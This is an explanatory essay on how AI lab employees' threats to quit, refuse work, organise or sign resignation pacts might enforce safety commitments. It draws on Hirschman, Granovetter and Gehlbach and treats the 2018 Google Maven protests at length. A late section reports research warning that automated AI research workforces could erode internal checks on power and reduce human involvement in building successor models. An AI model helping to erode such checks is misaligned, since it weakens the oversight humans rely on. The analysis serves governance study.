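# Employee voice and exit as enforcement of AI lab safety commitments

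## What AI labs have promised and what exit and voice mean

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have made public promises about how they will limit its dangers or restrict its uses. The best known of these safety pledges come from frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that train models at or near the highest capability of the day. Outsiders can rarely check whether a lab keeps its pledges, and for years no AI-specific law required it to. Employees can often see more, so people worried about AI risk have come to treat them as possible enforcers.

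Employees can press their employer in two broad ways. They can leave, or credibly threaten to leave, because its conduct has worsened, or they can try to change that conduct by objecting, petitioning, refusing work or reporting it to someone able to act. The economist Albert Hirschman named these responses exit and voice in 1970. His account of how each can strengthen or weaken the other fits AI labs fairly well, with some adjustments.

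### The main kinds of pledge

Some pledges limit how AI is used. Google's AI principles of June 2018, for example, ruled out AI for weapons. Other pledges promise resources for safety research. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems more capable than people.

A lab can also set conditions for training or releasing a model, as Anthropic did in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy. When it replaced that policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that the original rested on if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain level of capability, such as biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards. Anthropic defined the first sets of safeguards in detail and left those for much more capable models largely blank, to fill in later. According to *Anthropic’s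 RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if the required safeguards were not ready. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that both their own staff and outsiders would attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming. Their other promises included protecting their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and reporting publicly on what their models could do. Eight more companies signed the commitments that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

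### Why breaches often go unpunished

The White House commitments best show how hard it is to establish a breach, because researchers have checked whether companies kept them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and searched each company's own publications, up to the end of 2024, for evidence that it had met them. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

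Those scores measure disclosure, so a company with excellent security and no published account of it would also score zero. Wang and colleagues accept that some secrecy about security is reasonable. But well over a year after the first companies signed, careful outsiders could not tell a broken pledge from one that a company had kept without documenting it. Nobody had set up a way to monitor the commitments, and the wording often left open what would count as keeping them. Companies promised, for instance, to commit "generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and it is hard to imagine what evidence would prove that a company had failed to do so.

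More exact wording helps less than one might expect. Anthropic's if-then conditions were much more specific, but the company still often could not say whether a model had crossed a line. Once its models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they end. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards in these cases. A less cautious lab could have concluded from the same evidence that its model had not crossed the line, and no outsider could have shown that it was wrong.

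The company can also rewrite its own policy. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers version 1.0, from September 2023, and its revisions through July 2026, some of them substantive. A critical account by the blogger thezvi, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (April 2026), quotes a clause from the second version under which Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. Version 3.0, from February 2026, went further. It separated what Anthropic would do regardless of others from what it recommended to the whole industry, and it replaced many hard commitments with goals that the company describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared". Whether Anthropic broke a promise is disputed. Thezvi concedes that the text had always allowed revision, so in the narrow sense the changes did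 not breach it.

Competition was much of the reason. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive's remark to *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The argument has some merit, because if one lab stops and the others carry on, the world may be little safer and the cautious lab loses its influence. Anthropic adds that no company could meet some of the highest security standards alone. But a lab could use the same reasoning at almost any time against almost any pledge that requires sacrifice, and those are the pledges that most need enforcing.

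California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. California's law, SB 53, also allows fines against large developers that don't follow their own frameworks. But under that law the developer writes the framework and may change it, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. Anthropic addresses these laws partly through a separate compliance document, so much of its scaling policy is still voluntary.

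### Why employees are candidates

Employees know things that Wang and colleagues could not find out, such as whether a test took place before or after a launch, or whether a safety team received the computing power it was promised. A pledge also depends on employees to carry it out. Anthropic writes that it meant its policy as an "internal forcing function" that would make its growing staff treat safeguards as requirements for a launch, and it says this part succeeded. To meet its standard for models that might help with chemical or biological weapons, it built increasingly accurate filters to block dangerous content, and it activated the standard's safeguards in May 2025. Although this is the company's own assessment, it is an example of a pledge changing conduct with no apparent outside enforcer.

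Experienced AI researchers and engineers are also scarce. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, reported that they were offered pay packages as high as $10 million. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, described rivals trying to keep elite researchers with very high pay and strict noncompete clauses. A company that tries this hard to keep employees has some reason to listen to them, though how much depends on the bargaining conditions in each case.

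Labs have also used their principles to attract these people. On 2 January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote to Elon Musk that sharing all of OpenAI's science was the right strategy in the short term "for recruitment purposes". He added that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. The email, reproduced by the site Internal Tech Emails, is about openness rather than safety, but it shows that a founder judged a public principle partly by its effect on hiring. Lazzaro saw safety helping labs recruit in a similar way by May 2024, when Jan Leike, who had just resigned as co-head of an OpenAI safety team, took nearly the same job at Anthropic.

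A pledge may matter as much to people already in the job, because those who have cited it when defending their employer to friends and critics have a personal stake in it. Oliver Habryka, a critic of Anthropic quoted by thezvi, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the scaling policy bound the company. In his view, the policy made it socially acceptable for them to work there. His memories of private conversations are weak evidence by themselves, but one senior employee, Evan Hubinger, had argued in writing that the conditions under which Anthropic would pause were very clear.

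Still, that stake may not lead employees to put pressure on the company. Habryka also points out that some of the staff who vouched for the policy had helped to draft it and were probably involved in changing it. Employees' motives may be shifting too. The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries* relays a report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has become worried that new hires come for the money rather than the mission. Employees who did not join because of a pledge are unlikely to protest or quit if the company breaks it.

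### Hirschman's theory

Hirschman's book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is about how organisations learn that their performance has declined and how they recover. It grew out of a puzzle he encountered in Nigeria, where the state railway performed badly even though trucks competed with it for freight. Hirschman thought competition had reduced the pressure on the railway to improve, contrary to what economists would expect, because the shippers who switched to trucks were the ones who would have made the most trouble had they stayed. Public money covered the railway's losses, so their departure did not hurt it enough to force a change.

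Exit and voice both signal decline. When customers stop buying or members leave, managers see revenue or membership fall and look for the fault. The drop is hard to ignore but gives them little information about what went wrong. People who speak up can name the fault, but doing so takes effort, and someone in charge has to listen. Hirschman also noticed that to recover, an organisation needs some people who react quickly, which warns managers, and others who don't, which gives managers time to act. If everyone leaves at the first lapse, the organisation collapses before it can recover, and if nobody reacts, managers never learn that anything is wrong.

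He found that when a state school gets worse, the parents who care most about education are often the first to move their children to a private one, so the school loses the parents most likely to fight for improvement. This happens only when a better alternative is within reach. Without one, the people who care most stay and complain. AI researchers have often had somewhere to go. According to Lazzaro, Anthropic began with OpenAI executives who left in 2020 because they thought the company was putting commercial products ahead of safety. Each such departure may serve as a warning, but it also leaves the company with one fewer internal critic.

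Hirschman used "loyalty" to mean an attachment that keeps dissatisfied members from leaving at once, usually together with some hope that they or others can put things right. This gives them time to use voice. He did not think loyalty was always healthy, since an organisation can also keep members by making it hard to leave, and complaints from members who cannot leave may have little effect.

The possibility of exit also gives voice much of its force. Hirschman argued that easy exit makes people less willing to use voice but makes voice more effective when they do, though he later qualified this picture after studying the fall of East Germany. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* treats the idea as a game in which exit causes a loss that leaders can prevent by choosing a different policy. Suppose a lab would lose 10 units if a research team left and 4 if it kept a disputed promise.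 Keeping the team leaves 6 units to share, and voice, which Gehlbach defines as taking part in setting policy, is how members get a share of that gain. Without a credible threat to leave, there would be nothing to share, so a loyal member who might eventually leave is in a stronger position than one who never would or one who already has.

In a later essay, also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman described much of the book as an attempt to persuade economists that voice mattered. Later readers have found him too hopeful that institutions would listen. Public Books' *Listen Closely*, a reassessment after fifty years, observes that he assumed governments and firms would heed what people told them.

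### Harms that one cannot leave, and officials who stayed

Hirschman saw that many organisations, unlike a toothpaste brand, produce things that people cannot escape by leaving. Parents who choose a private school still live in a town shaped by the state school, and a citizen who resigns from a government still lives with its wars. He argued that the real choice in such cases is between voice from inside and voice from outside, and that someone who leaves has reason to keep fighting. Similarly, a researcher who believes that an AI lab is taking risks with everyone's safety does not escape those risks by moving to another employer.

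This can become a reason never to leave. If an organisation can do great harm, even a little influence over it seems worth having, and the worse it behaves, the more a conscientious member feels obliged to stay and prevent something worse. Hirschman had in mind the American officials who doubted the Vietnam War but did not resign over it. He drew on *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (Thomson, 1968) to describe how this worked from day to day. James Thomson had been an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966.

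Thomson called the process the domestication of dissenters. When George Ball, a senior State Department official, began to voice doubts, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam and occasionally asked for his views. Ball could feel that he had fought for what was right, and the others that they had given his side a full hearing, while the escalation continued. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admits he enjoyed being called his superior's "favorite dove". Hirschman added that a dissenter with a fixed role becomes predictable, so colleagues can discount his objections in advance. By accepting the role, Hirschman argued, the dissenter also gives up his strongest weapon, the threat to resign in protest.

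Thomson also described what he called the "effectiveness" trap, in which officials kept quiet on each issue to preserve their influence on the next. He thought the trap was stronger in Washington than in a parliamentary system, where a minister who resigns can return to the back benches and keep arguing. The doubters also ended up handling public relations, because their own doubts made them good at soothing critics. This is one participant's recollection, and nobody can say what a well-timed resignation would have done. Thomson allows that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier.

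### How lab staff differ

Those officials resemble the staff of an AI lab more than any of Hirschman's other examples, including the shippers and parents, because they were employees working on the very thing they objected to. A firm loses revenue when a customer leaves, whereas a lab loses an engineer's labour and knowledge, which the engineer will probably take to a competitor. The exit may therefore weaken one lab and speed up another. Engineers also risk more by complaining, since an employer can dismiss them, while firms seldom turn away customers who complain. Staff know far more than customers do, but confidentiality agreements may stop them from telling anyone else.

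Hirschman's parents want a better school for their own children, whereas a safety pledge mainly benefits members of the public who do not work at the lab, have no vote in it and may never hear of a dispute over the pledge. Employees can use their leverage to defend the pledge, but they can equally use it to protect their colleagues, the value of their shares or a chief executive they admire.

Hirschman was also writing mostly about lapses, where managers had let standards slip and would want to fix the problem once they knew about it. That fits a lab whose safety tests have become careless under deadline pressure, but not one whose leaders have weighed a pledge against the competition and decided to drop it. Those leaders already know what they are doing, so an objection will change their decision only if they stand to lose something by ignoring it.

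## What makes a threat to quit or refuse work effective

How much leaders stand to lose depends on who would actually leave and how badly the lab needs those people. A simple bargaining model treats these as separate calculations, one by the employee and one by management. The model measures everything in money, which is crude, but it helps show which threats a lab can safely ignore.

### The employee's side

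Suppose a lab is about to break a safety pledge and an engineer would have to help. Let M be the amount she would give up to avoid taking part. O is the value of her outside option, the best job or income she could have after leaving. S is the value of staying, including her salary, her unvested equity (shares she receives only if she stays) and intangibles such as the hope of doing some good from inside. She leaves if M + O is greater than S.

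In a hypothetical case, staying at a lab that has breached a safety commitment is worth $5 million to an employee over the next two years, and her best rival offer is worth $3 million. She will leave only if not taking part in the breach is worth more than $2 million to her. Shares she already owns don't count in this comparison if she keeps them either way, though they may make it easier for her to give up the extra $2 million.

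People seem to demand higher pay for work they think is wrong. Schneider, Brun and Weber, in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, found that such work pays more, both in administrative data and in experiments. That supports including M in the model, but we can't tell from it how large M is for an AI researcher, because someone whose lab quietly shortens a safety test may not see her part in it as immoral.

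The effectiveness of a threat to quit depends partly on where the employee would go. An engineer who objects to her lab dropping a pledge gains little by moving to a rival that never made one, because she would be doing the same work there. If several labs weaken their pledges at about the same time, she has less reason to leave, even though her outside offers may be as high as before.

A threat to quit has force only if the employee would leave if the lab broke its pledge and stay if it didn't. Staying must be worth more to her than her outside offer, but the difference must be smaller than the weight she gives to a broken pledge. If the outside offer is already worth more than staying, she will probably go anyway, so management gains nothing by giving in to her. If she would stay even after the lab broke its pledge, she is bluffing. Management has a fair chance of spotting the bluff, since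 it sets her pay and knows when her shares vest.

### Management's side

Management keeps a safety pledge when it expects to lose more from the staff's reaction than it would gain by breaking the pledge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a breach is worth $500 million because the lab could release a model months earlier. If 100 employees resign and each departure costs the lab $1 million, the lab loses $100 million and is still $400 million ahead. If only six resign but each departure costs $100 million, the lab loses $600 million and ends up $100 million worse off than if it had kept the pledge.

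Those six employees' threats to leave also have to be believable. If management thinks each of them is 80% likely to leave, its expected loss is $480 million and it breaks the pledge. The probability has to be above about 83% for the threat to work.

Management can also pay people to stay. If an extra $20 million each would keep all six, the breach costs the lab $120 million instead of $600 million. Even paying two of them and losing the other four would cost $440 million, still less than the gain. So six hard-to-replace people can protect a pledge only if most of them would turn down very large sums, or if management learns too late that their threat is serious.

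It is hard for outsiders to know how many such people a lab has. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, relays one technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model. The number had grown since, but the commentary still holds that losing staff could be fatal to an AI lab, though not to most technology companies. Alexander Turner describes similar reasoning in *Why I left Google DeepMind*. He looked for a few hard-to-replace colleagues who might be ready to walk out. The Brookings commentary also concedes that perhaps no single employee can stop a release, because leaders control the budgets, and that others replace those who resign.

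For everyone else, the job market matters more. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over its work on a Pentagon AI project, told Fortune (2026) that layoffs and cost-cutting across the technology sector had weakened employees' influence and made organising harder. In the model, layoffs lower O and make replacements easier to find, so the threat becomes less believable and carrying it out would harm the lab less.

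Refusing to work on a particular project costs an employee less than quitting, at least at first, because her pay and vesting continue. Its effect depends on whether the lab can give the task to someone else. If it can, she avoids doing work she objects to, but the project goes ahead. If it can't, her refusal may delay the project as much as a resignation would, and she is still there to negotiate. But the lab may fire her, so she needs to be able to afford losing her job or be too valuable for the lab to fire.

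Threats to quit can also discourage a lab from keeping a safety pledge. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* points out that a pause in development would most affect the people who make models more capable. They tend to have high status and long-standing connections in the company, and they could threaten to join a competitor if the lab paused. Management therefore has to compare the employees it would lose by breaking the pledge with those it would lose by keeping it.

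### Why willing people may not act

An employee deciding whether to sign a threat to resign will look at how many colleagues have already signed. Someone who signs alone takes a large risk and probably changes nothing, but signing alongside hundreds of others is much safer, and nobody has to leave if the threat works.

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) proposes that each person has a threshold for joining a collective action, which is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to exceed the drawbacks. Granovetter's main example was a riot, but he also discussed strikes, and he expected teachers without tenure to wait for more colleagues to strike than teachers with tenure would.

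Suppose ten engineers will each sign a letter once a certain number of colleagues have signed, and their thresholds run from 0 to 9. The engineer with threshold 0 signs first, which is enough for the engineer with threshold 1, and so on until all ten have signed. If the engineer with threshold 1 instead needed two signatures, the average threshold would rise only from 4.5 to 4.6, but nobody would sign second and the letter would end with one name.

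Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what people want from what a group does. A letter with one signature could come from a team in which nearly everyone was willing to sign, and a letter with every name on it may include many people who would never have acted without the others. The example also suggests that an organiser should look for one more person willing to sign unconditionally, because if any of the nine who are holding back did so, all ten would end up signing.

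Real people don't follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, reran Granovetter's model with some randomness, so that people occasionally act before their threshold is reached or fail to act after it. In their simulations, this mostly removed the outcome's sensitivity to small gaps between thresholds. At the lower of their two main noise levels, their formula gives each of the two engineers waiting for a second signature about a 12% chance of signing anyway in each round.

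The effect was much stronger in larger groups. That should make a company-wide letter less fragile than one from a small team, provided people can see who else has signed. If each team hears only about its own members, a campaign with plenty of support across the company can still stall in every team.

A good job offer made to all employees at once can make it much easier for them to threaten to quit together. When Microsoft offered jobs to OpenAI's staff in November 2023, it gave the whole workforce a better alternative to staying, which should have lowered most people's threshold for joining a threat to leave.

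### What a formal model adds

Granovetter takes thresholds as given, and his model has no employer who can respond. In Gehlbach's game, leaders play that role and divide a benefit of size 1 with members. If the members have not organised, leaders make one offer, just good enough to stop them leaving. Organising uses up some of the members' payoff but lets them bargain, and Gehlbach assumes that the two sides then split equally whatever they save by avoiding an exit.

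Let E be what the members would get by leaving and L what the leaders would have left if they did. Unorganised members get E. Organised members get (1 + E − L)/2, so organising is worthwhile only if it costs less than (1 − E − L)/2. Some invented numbers show how this works for a lab and its staff:

| Situation | E | L | Staff get if unorganised | Staff get if organised | Most that organising is worth |
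|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Better jobs elsewhere | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Staff easier to replace | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

Better jobs elsewhere help staff whether or not they organise, but also give them less reason to do so. This may be part of why AI researchers, who have some of the best outside options of any workers, have rarely built lasting organisations of their own. Organising is also hardly worth the trouble when the lab can easily replace its staff. Gehlbach gives the example of Russian workers in the 1990s who put up with months of unpaid wages. Many of their employers dominated the local job market and had little to fear if workers left.

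In this model, nobody leaves, because leaders always offer just enough to prevent it. Counting resignations is a poor way to measure leverage, since the most effective threats may leave no record. This result assumes that everyone wants the same thing and knows what the others want. Real resignations can mean that one side misjudged the other, or that leaders were content to let some people go.

Gehlbach also finds that leaders always gain by making it harder to organise, but not always by making it harder to leave. Blocking exit lets leaders offer members less, but it also gives members more reason to organise. East Germany's government encouraged some of its loudest opponents to emigrate while it suppressed protest at home. A lab could take a milder approach, making it easy for persistent critics to leave on good terms while discouraging staff from discussing their concerns with each other.

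If loyalty only makes leaving more painful, leaders can exploit it by offering members less. But loyalty that makes speaking up feel like a duty makes organising easier, and members may end up better off.

Gehlbach's model has gaps that matter for AI labs. It assumes that members organise whenever they would benefit from it, which Granovetter's engineers fail to do. Its members also bargain over something that benefits them personally, which is seldom true of a safety pledge. And some political scientists dislike models in which all influence comes from the ability to leave. An engineer who can't afford to quit may still have influence because they know something that a regulator or journalist wants to hear.

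### A pact to resign together

A 2026 proposal would address the coordination problem by having employees worried about AI risk sign the same promise to resign if their lab crossed certain red lines. A third party would hold the signatures and tell the employer how many employees had signed, but not who they were. The third party might also decide whether the lab had crossed a line.

The proposal starts with a researcher who, when she joined, told her boss what would make her quit. If the lab then goes back on its safety commitments, she is unlikely to get the decision reversed alone. If she stays and names a new red line, her boss has less reason to believe her. If she and others made a shared promise, she would not have to act alone, and the wording would be fixed in advance.

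A pact could also deal with the problem in Granovetter's example, where nobody is willing to sign second. Callisto, a system for reporting sexual assault, can hold a report back until enough people have named the same person. A pact could work similarly if each engineer promised to resign only if a certain number of others had promised too. In the ten-person example, all ten could then sign at once without anyone having to go first, because each would have nine others alongside.

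Outsiders could also use the number of signatures to judge how seriously a lab takes safety. A lab's advertised concern for safety would be less convincing if none of its employees were willing to sign.

The author concedes that the proposal has several faults, and that the red lines are the hardest part. Nobody will give up millions of dollars in equity because a model behaved badly in one test, so an employer would not believe a threat over something minor. But by the time a lab does something grave enough, a mass resignation may be too late to help. The employer could also study the wording and find ways to carry on without technically crossing a line. A third party with the power to judge whether a line has been crossed could prevent some of this, but the threat would then depend on that party's judgement and on what it can find out about the lab.

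Many researchers also have visas tied to their jobs, or a lot of unvested equity. One proposal is for non-profits to offer jobs to people who resign, which would help with visas. But the jobs would have to be real, and a small charity could suddenly have to pay dozens of expensive researchers.

Confidentiality makes people willing to sign, but it also makes it easier for them to back out. When the trigger comes, each signatory must decide again whether to resign, probably while holding a large retention offer. A public promise adds to M because breaking it would be embarrassing, but if nobody knows who signed, nobody knows who failed to resign. Disclosing the names once the trigger is met would help, though fewer people might sign on those terms.

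Critics of the pact note that resigning uses up an employee's leverage. A milder first step, such as refusing to work on the disputed model, would let the employee still threaten to resign later.

### What a union could do

A union would be the more traditional way to combine bargaining power, but US law makes it hard to use one to enforce a safety pledge. The National Labor Relations Act requires employers to bargain over wages, hours and other terms and conditions of employment, but lets them refuse to discuss wider business strategy. A decision to release a model or rewrite a safety policy looks much more like strategy than like working conditions.

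The act's protections do not cover supervisors, which could exclude people who lead research teams, who may be among the hardest to replace. Striking is also risky because employers can hire permanent replacements for workers who strike over economic demands, under the Supreme Court's 1938 decision in *NLRB v. Mackay Radio*. The replaced strikers go on a list for future vacancies but have no right to displace their replacements. Workers who strike over an employer's unfair labour practices, by contrast, can get their jobs back.

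Defenders of unions have good replies to some of these objections. Leading a team does not by itself make someone a supervisor. The legal test depends on whether the person has authority to do things such as hire, fire, discipline or direct others, using independent judgement. The labour lawyer Matt Bruenig disputed much of the pact author's pessimism about unions, and the author came to think that a union might be possible.

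A union can protect a safety pledge without bargaining over it. It could negotiate a rule against dismissal without good cause, severance pay, help with immigration, or vesting that continues during a strike. It could also build up a strike fund. These are all ordinary employment matters, and they would make it easier for an employee to refuse work or leave. Staff at Google DeepMind's London office want to go further and negotiate a right to refuse some projects on ethical grounds, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), published shortly before their vote on a union.

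Some people object to employees jointly threatening to quit or refuse work because they think workers shouldn't collude any more than companies should. This objection is stronger against a union trying to raise pay than against employees trying to protect people outside the company from a danger it is creating, because protecting outsiders is closer to the usual economic case for interfering with a market.

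### What happens when AI does the work

All of these threats depend on the lab needing its employees, and during 2026 AI took over much of what they used to do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) collects the labs' own figures. By November, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour.

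Writing code is only part of research, so the share of work that AI leads may be a more useful figure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* put this share at 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from about 1% or less around the start of spring. It counts tasks that Claude completes with only high-level human supervision. In one project described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, agents designed every experiment and people did little except set the direction.

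METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), cited by Pistillo and colleagues, found that AI is probably helping Anthropic's models improve on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. METR had unusually deep access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative.

Staff seem to be losing leverage. If agents can take over an engineer's work, her resignation hurts the lab less and her refusal may barely affect it. In Gehlbach's terms, L rises, so employees can expect less from bargaining and have less reason to organise. Their leverage could fall much further. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that once AI matches expert researchers at roughly today's running costs, one leading developer's computers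 could support the equivalent of millions of them. The largest labs now employ thousands of people. The paper warns that such a workforce could erode checks on power, including those inside companies. The staff's ability to withhold their labour is one of those checks.

But automation could make a few people more important for a while. When agents do most of a job quickly, the steps that still need a person hold up everything else. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that Claude spends about 80% of its working sessions waiting for human input. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish. People also still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model.

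If automation cut the cost of each of the 100 ordinary resignations in the earlier invented example from $1 million to $100,000, all of them together would cost the lab only $10 million. If the cost of losing each of the six scarce people rose from $100 million to $150 million, losing four of them would outweigh the $500 million gain, where it used to take all six, and four people can coordinate much more easily than a hundred.

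None of the 2026 figures measures leverage directly, but both effects are plausible, and together they would move power from ordinary staff to a small senior group. That may not be good for safety pledges, because the people who approve training runs and releases include chief executives and chief scientists, who may well be the ones deciding to break the pledge. Having fewer people involved in the work would also mean fewer witnesses to a breach.

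Even this concentrated leverage may not last. According to Pistillo and colleagues, frontier labs expect AI to be developing its own successors without human involvement sometime between 2027 and 2028. If that is right, a resignation pact signed today could be triggered when the lab no longer needs most of the people who signed it. Employees who want to use their leverage would have to choose red lines that a lab is likely to reach soon, even though colleagues will be least willing to resign over those lines.

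## The 2018 Google protests and the pledge they produced

Google's best-known promise about AI, not to build it for weapons, began as a demand from its staff. In early 2018, employees discovered that the company was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google had no clear policy on military AI that they could hold it to, so they asked it to write one. By June, Google had made the promise and decided not to renew its Pentagon contract.

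### A contract that few employees knew about

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. Maven's software would automatically pick out vehicles and other objects in as many as 38 categories, according to *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, the March 2018 Gizmodo article by Conger and Cameron that broke the story.

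Google had won its share of the work the previous September, as a subcontractor to the Virginia company ECS Federal. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes messages from Aileen Black, of Google's defence sales team. She wrote that Google would get $15 million over 18 months, and she expected the budget to grow to $250 million a year. The Pentagon had agreed not to mention Google without Google's approval. Fei-Fei Li, then head scientist at Google Cloud, warned colleagues that the deal would be "red meat to the media". Black thought the news would get out anyway and suggested announcing it on Google's terms, but the company never did.

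Most staff outside the cloud division first heard of the contract in February 2018, when questions about it spread on internal message boards. Google responded that it was only supplying open-source software for use on unclassified data, that the software flagged images for a person to review, and that it was for "non-offensive uses only". This account was at best incomplete. According to an internal timeline that The Intercept also obtained, Google engineers visited an air force base to meet the analysts who would use the product, and worked with the military to improve it.

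### Refusals, a petition and resignations

Earlier in 2018, nine engineers in Google's cloud division had refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that keeps one customer's data on separate hardware and would have helped Google win sensitive military contracts. In BNN Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018), one source said that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, agreed to postpone the feature, and another said that the engineers got its scope reduced.

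The air gap was not very hard to build, and Google could easily have given the job to someone else, so the bargaining model in the previous section predicts that the nine would have had little leverage. But current and former employees said that the nine's refusal was a catalyst for the much larger protest over Maven. In Granovetter's terms, the nine had low thresholds, and others followed once they had acted.

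The main protest was a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which became public on 4 April 2018. Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* reproduces it in full. The letter opens with the statement that "Google should not be in the business of war". It asks Google to cancel Maven immediately and to "draft, publicize and enforce" a policy that neither the company nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

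Much of the letter is about Google's own interests. It predicts that Maven will "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent". It also argues that Microsoft and Amazon's participation does not excuse Google's, because Google's history, its motto "don't be evil" and its reach into users' lives set it apart.

About 3,000 employees had signed the letter when it became public. By the start of June, more than 4,000 had signed, only about 5% of Google's full-time staff. More than 700 academics signed a separate letter asking Google to end the contract and commit not to develop military technology.

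In May, Gizmodo (2018) reported that about a dozen employees were resigning, partly because of Maven, in what it called the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Some also objected to the company's sponsorship of a conservative political conference, and several thought executives had become less open and less willing to listen. One said they could no longer recommend Google in good faith, and so had begun to wonder why they were still there.

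Google was still defending the project at that point, so the pressure seemed to have achieved little. Then, on 1 June, Google Cloud head Diane Greene told her staff the contract would lapse in March 2019. "There will be no follow-on to Maven," she said, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

### Why Google gave way

At the same meeting, Greene said that Google would not choose to pursue Maven now because the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to Gizmodo's account, which Boing Boing reprints in *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). The account paraphrases her, and "backlash" could mean criticism from staff, the press or both.

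The effects of employee protest and press coverage are hard to separate, because employees supplied much of the news. They told Gizmodo about the contract, and The Intercept published the leaked emails on 31 May, the day before Greene's announcement. The timing suggests press coverage at least hurried the decision. Greene was worried about publicity. She had told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million, and a week after the announcement she admitted in an internal note that this was wrong. She wrote that she had not corrected it sooner because the correction would have leaked and started another "press cycle".

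Giving up the contract also cost Google little. Its parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $111 billion in 2017, so even $250 million a year would have added only about 0.2%. The leaked emails suggest that Maven was worth more to Google than the contract's price. Black described Maven as "directly related" to the Pentagon's move to cloud computing, on which the Pentagon planned to spend billions, and said the Pentagon was speeding up a security certification that Google needed. But Google could still compete for that larger business after dropping Maven, and Greene's division continued to pursue it.

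The effect on recruitment is harder to judge. A dozen resignations made little difference to the workforce of a company of roughly 80,000 people. If managers were worried, it was presumably that more employees might leave or that candidates might turn down offers. The academics' letter may have added to any such worry, since Google hired many of its AI researchers from universities. But the emails The Intercept quoted, which predate the protest, are about publicity, not hiring.

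Staff pressure was probably necessary, because the press would have paid much less attention without it, and it probably worked partly because Google was giving up so little. The case is therefore weak evidence about what employees could do when a great deal of money is at stake.

### What the AI Principles ruled out

Google published its AI Principles on 7 June 2018, six days after Greene's announcement. They consist of seven general objectives, such as being socially beneficial and avoiding unfair bias, and four kinds of application that Google said it would not design or deploy:

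- Technologies likely to cause overall harm. Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only if it believed that the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks".
- Weapons, and any other technology whose main purpose or use is to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people".
- Technologies that collect or use information for surveillance in breach of "internationally accepted norms".
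- Technologies whose purpose conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

The same document said that Google would keep working with the military in many other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue.

The principles promised much less than the letter had asked for. The employees wanted a ban on all warfare technology, and most of what an army uses is not a weapon. Even Maven might have been allowed, since its software labelled objects in video for a human analyst, and Google had always maintained that this was not an offensive use. One could argue that finding targets "directly facilitates" injury, but the principles did not settle the question and left Google to interpret its own wording. The surveillance clause referred to international norms without specifying which ones. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague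 Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, called the promise vague on the day it came out.

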